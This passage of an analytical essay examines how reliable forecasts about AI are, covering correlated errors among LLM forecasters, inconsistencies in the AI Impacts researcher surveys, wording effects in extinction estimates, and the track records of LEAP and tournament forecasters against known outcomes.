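Larger models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, published in May 2026, compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so any average of their forecasts would overestimate it too. The correlation makes the three models worth only about 1.2 independent ones. This is slightly below the paper's own figure, which strengthens its conclusion that asking three models is barely better than asking one.

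Some of this correlation is unavoidable. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question make identical errors, because their forecasts miss each outcome by the same amount, so a correlation of 0.77 does not mean that the models share 77% of their biases. But many of the models' errors were avoidable. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, while the human forecasters on the site, who could follow the news, scored 0.084.

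The models in that comparison may also have seen some of the outcomes in their training data. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, avoided this problem by testing 15 models, without internet access, on 94 questions that were settled only after every model's training data ended. The plain average of their forecasts scored 0.313, worse than answering 50% every time. Given one statement that came true and one that did not, the average gave the true one the higher probability 49.8% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss.

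The individual answers did contain some information, but not much. Douven fitted a weight for each model on 160 older questions and applied the weights to the 94 new ones. The weighted combination ranked a true statement above a false one 63% of the time. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, so when one of those models gave a high probability, the combined forecast went down. A plain average can't use this information. Even the weighted combination scored 0.241, which is only just better than always saying 50%.

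*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting company Mantic, reports a more encouraging result. The researchers gave five stronger models research material for each question, then looked for the best panel of five forecasts on 113 questions. They used a score on which always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The best panel took two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but it was the hardest to replace. The best panel without it scored about 1.7 points lower, while leaving out either Gemini or GPT-5 lowered the score by less than 0.1, because those two made such similar forecasts that one could replace the other.

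The size of this benefit is uncertain. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best of 101 panels using the same questions they scored them on, which favours lucky combinations, and they give no confidence intervals. They also allowed at most three forecasts from any one model, so a panel of only the best model could not have won. In a separate test that allowed a single model to take all the weight, a mixture of three models still did best. They measured how much the models' forecasts differed, which is not quite the same as how much their errors differed. Their models were also within a few points of each other in accuracy. In the Fermi experiment, the best model was so much more accurate than the others that adding them usually made the result worse, even when their errors were different.

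## What surveys and scored forecasts about AI show

AI researchers cannot see the future of AI, but they have more to go on than the Emperor's subjects, almost none of whom have seen him. They watch the technology change from month to month and would probably expect its milestones later if it changed more slowly, so their forecasts should contain some signal. Rewording the questions or asking different people reveals part of the error that the forecasters share, and comparing forecasts with outcomes reveals more.

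### A gap of 69 years

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates ought to be close together.

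To keep the survey short, the organisers gave most questions to a random subset of respondents. The date for tasks is based on 1,714 people's answers, and the date for occupations on 774. The organisers also randomly assigned half the respondents to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event, and the other half to give probabilities for fixed years. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

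With random assignment, only chance should separate the two groups' views, but a rough calculation shows that chance can't produce a gap this large. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers. Among people who named years, at least half of those with the occupations question put the 50% date 70 or more years away. Only about 15% of those with the tasks question put it more than 50 years away. The groups had roughly 390 and 860 people, so the difference between the two percentages has a standard error of about 3 points. The actual difference is at least 35 points, about twelve times as much. The gap between the two dates was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

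Grace and her colleagues do not know why the two questions got different answers. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have made full automation seem harder. Answers to the tasks question also depended on its format. People who named years put the 50% date 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The same wording shifts everyone's answers in the same way, so this error is shared.

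The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, so the larger 2023 sample roughly halved the standard error. Yet in the fourteen months between the surveys, the tasks date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the occupations date moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. In a preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) warn that the narrower band around the 2023 average reflects the larger sample, not growing agreement. Some of the shift was reasonable, since ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. But surveying more researchers in 2022 would not have helped, because none of them had that news yet.

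Individual answers varied widely. When Adamczewski combined the two questions, the middle half of respondents gave between a 1% and a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. His combined forecast reaches 50% in 2073, but he concedes that one might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". Among people who named years, the median answer to the occupations question was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 because the organisers recorded "never" as 100 million years. Three such answers are enough to produce that mean.

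Few readers hear about the gap. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the preprint. Seven gave at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the earlier one.

### Who answered and what they knew

Much of the press coverage focused on another result, that half the respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections from researchers who received the survey. Thomas Dietterich, former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed that AI was an existential threat. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that such invitations attract junior people, who get less email, and people eager to make their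 views known.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers the criticism that her sample was biased in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). Only 15% of the people she contacted took part, but she considers this normal for a survey of this size. The invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who began, 95% finished, so few can have quit in protest over the extinction questions. Only about 10% reported a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had given the subject little or no thought, the median risk estimate was also 5%.

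This last reply is convincing about selection, since worried people clearly did not produce the 5%. But it makes the respondents look more like the Emperor's subjects, because people who had discussed the topic at most a few times gave the same median as the whole group. One would expect that if 5% were simply a figure that circulates in the field. It doesn't prove that, because people who had thought about the topic a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures, perhaps for good reasons. Dietterich also complained that most respondents were probably not doing a careful risk analysis, and even a high response rate would not rule that out.

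Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates, and the paper notes that its respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that they disagree too much for many of them to be close to the truth. She also defends the survey because it shows that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, which people used to deny. The large sample is useful for that purpose, and the standard error is the right measure, because the question is what researchers believe.

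### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine predictions, found a much larger effect of wording when it asked college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered as a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the first figure is 750,000 times the second.

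A larger sample would have made both medians more precise, but they would still have been far apart. There is also no neutral way to combine them, since their ordinary average is 2.5% and their geometric mean is about 1 in 17,000.

These were members of the public, and AI Impacts gives reasons to doubt that its own respondents were as easily swayed. Someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to type a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of them meant tiny probabilities. Grace adds that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen the effect only once, and that the lower answers may not be more reliable. The examples may well have pulled people towards tiny numbers, so it is unclear which format, if either, shows what people really think.

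### Asking different people

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in 2025. It chose 339 experts for the panel, according to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, whom the institute recruits for their accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The table compares the panel's answers from April and May 2026 with those of other groups.

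| Respondents | Event | 50% or median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Volunteers forecasting AI progress in 2025 | The same | 2030 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| 59 attendees of an existential-risk summit, 2026 | AGI, under a different definition | 2033 |

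The surveys define artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines it as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives by 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and the date by which AGI is 50% likely is closer to 2057.

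Definitions can't explain all the differences. The first two groups in the table gave dates 17 years apart for the same event, which includes physical work. LEAP's experts gave a later date than the volunteers, even though the LEAP definition excludes physical work. Some of the 17-year gap may reflect news that arrived between the surveys, but the volunteers also came to the survey differently, mostly as followers and newsletter readers of AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. People who attend a summit on existential risk have also often decided beforehand that powerful AI may come soon. They may be right and have studied the evidence more closely than others. But their median date of 2033 partly reflects who came to the summit, and inviting more people of the same kind would not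 correct for that.

LEAP's question also calls for a forecast of opinion, because it asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. In an earlier question of this kind, the institute asked its panellists what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030, and it reported the average answer of 23% as a 23% chance of rapid progress. This was a mistake, according to the critique that publicised the 750,000-fold difference, because a candidate whom forecasters expect to win 55% of the vote does not have a 55% chance of winning. The institute then changed the wording in its report, and a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), its launch post, welcomed the correction.

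### Forecasts with known outcomes

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

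| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress every time. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four occurring would be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on the same general advance in AI, so a single wrong assumption about its speed could have caused every miss. The results are therefore much weaker evidence than those odds suggest. The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected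 machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Averaging still helped, as the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts across the questions with known outcomes. The participants also knew something about the subject, since educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. Combining the forecasts removed a lot of the error particular to each forecaster, but the error they shared was large enough that there was no evidence that even the median beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

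The most accurate forecasters in the tournament did not agree about extinction, and accuracy on the short-term questions had no significant correlation with views about long-term risks. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, but according to Grace and colleagues, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

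The 421 volunteers who forecast AI progress for 2025 did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Known when forecasting | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
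| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right overall, though the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. The survey's respondents were predicting only a year ahead, while the tournament's participants were predicting about three years ahead. The respondents were also unusually enthusiastic about AI, yet they expected only half the actual revenue. Part of that shortfall came from the survey, which gave everyone an outdated starting figure for revenue. Everyone who multiplied that figure by an expected growth rate carried the same error into their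 answer.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before that and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined median was between these, almost exactly equal to the outcome.

Many respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. These ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average for the five benchmarks, but only 58% for revenue. They are a much better guide to the uncertainty than a standard error, because each forecaster can allow for surprises that would affect everybody.

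The survey's benchmark scores don't show whether to trust the respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 or those who expected it later. The AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, found that the first group did no better on benchmarks than the second. Epoch AI found that the second group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. These results weaken the "naive" reading that the project suggests in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which is that AI may be roughly on track for 2030 because respondents were about right on benchmarks and their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030.

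LEAP's experts have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five.

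In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, experts and members of the public predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos.

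These early results make forecasters look somewhat worse than they are. A result in January can show that a forecast of the year's best score was too low, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until the year ends. So the first forecasts to fail will be the ones that were too low, even if just as many were too high.

### A Millennium Prize problem

The same asymmetry affects LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved only one of them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the question asked how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of these problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert gave 60% for 2040, and Bazir, in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, reports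 20% for 2030.

On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). LEAP's question requires only substantial assistance from AI, so Claude's part should count. That would be more than three years before the date by which the experts had given a 20% chance of such a result. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents had estimated that such a problem would be solved in 27 years, although they were considering what AI could do by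 itself. Alpöge describes guiding Claude's approach until near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

The proof does not show that the 20% forecast was wrong, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Testing the figure would require many forecasts of about 20%, on questions that do not all depend on the speed of AI progress.

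One event can still shift our trust between forecasters. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least 81% for 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less. Suppose we had equal trust in two experts, one at 81% and the other at 30%. The first considered the proof 2.7 times as likely as the second did, so we should now put about 73% of our trust in the first and 27% in the second. That change is real but hardly decisive, and a panel of a million experts would not have made it more decisive, because the same proof settles all their forecasts.
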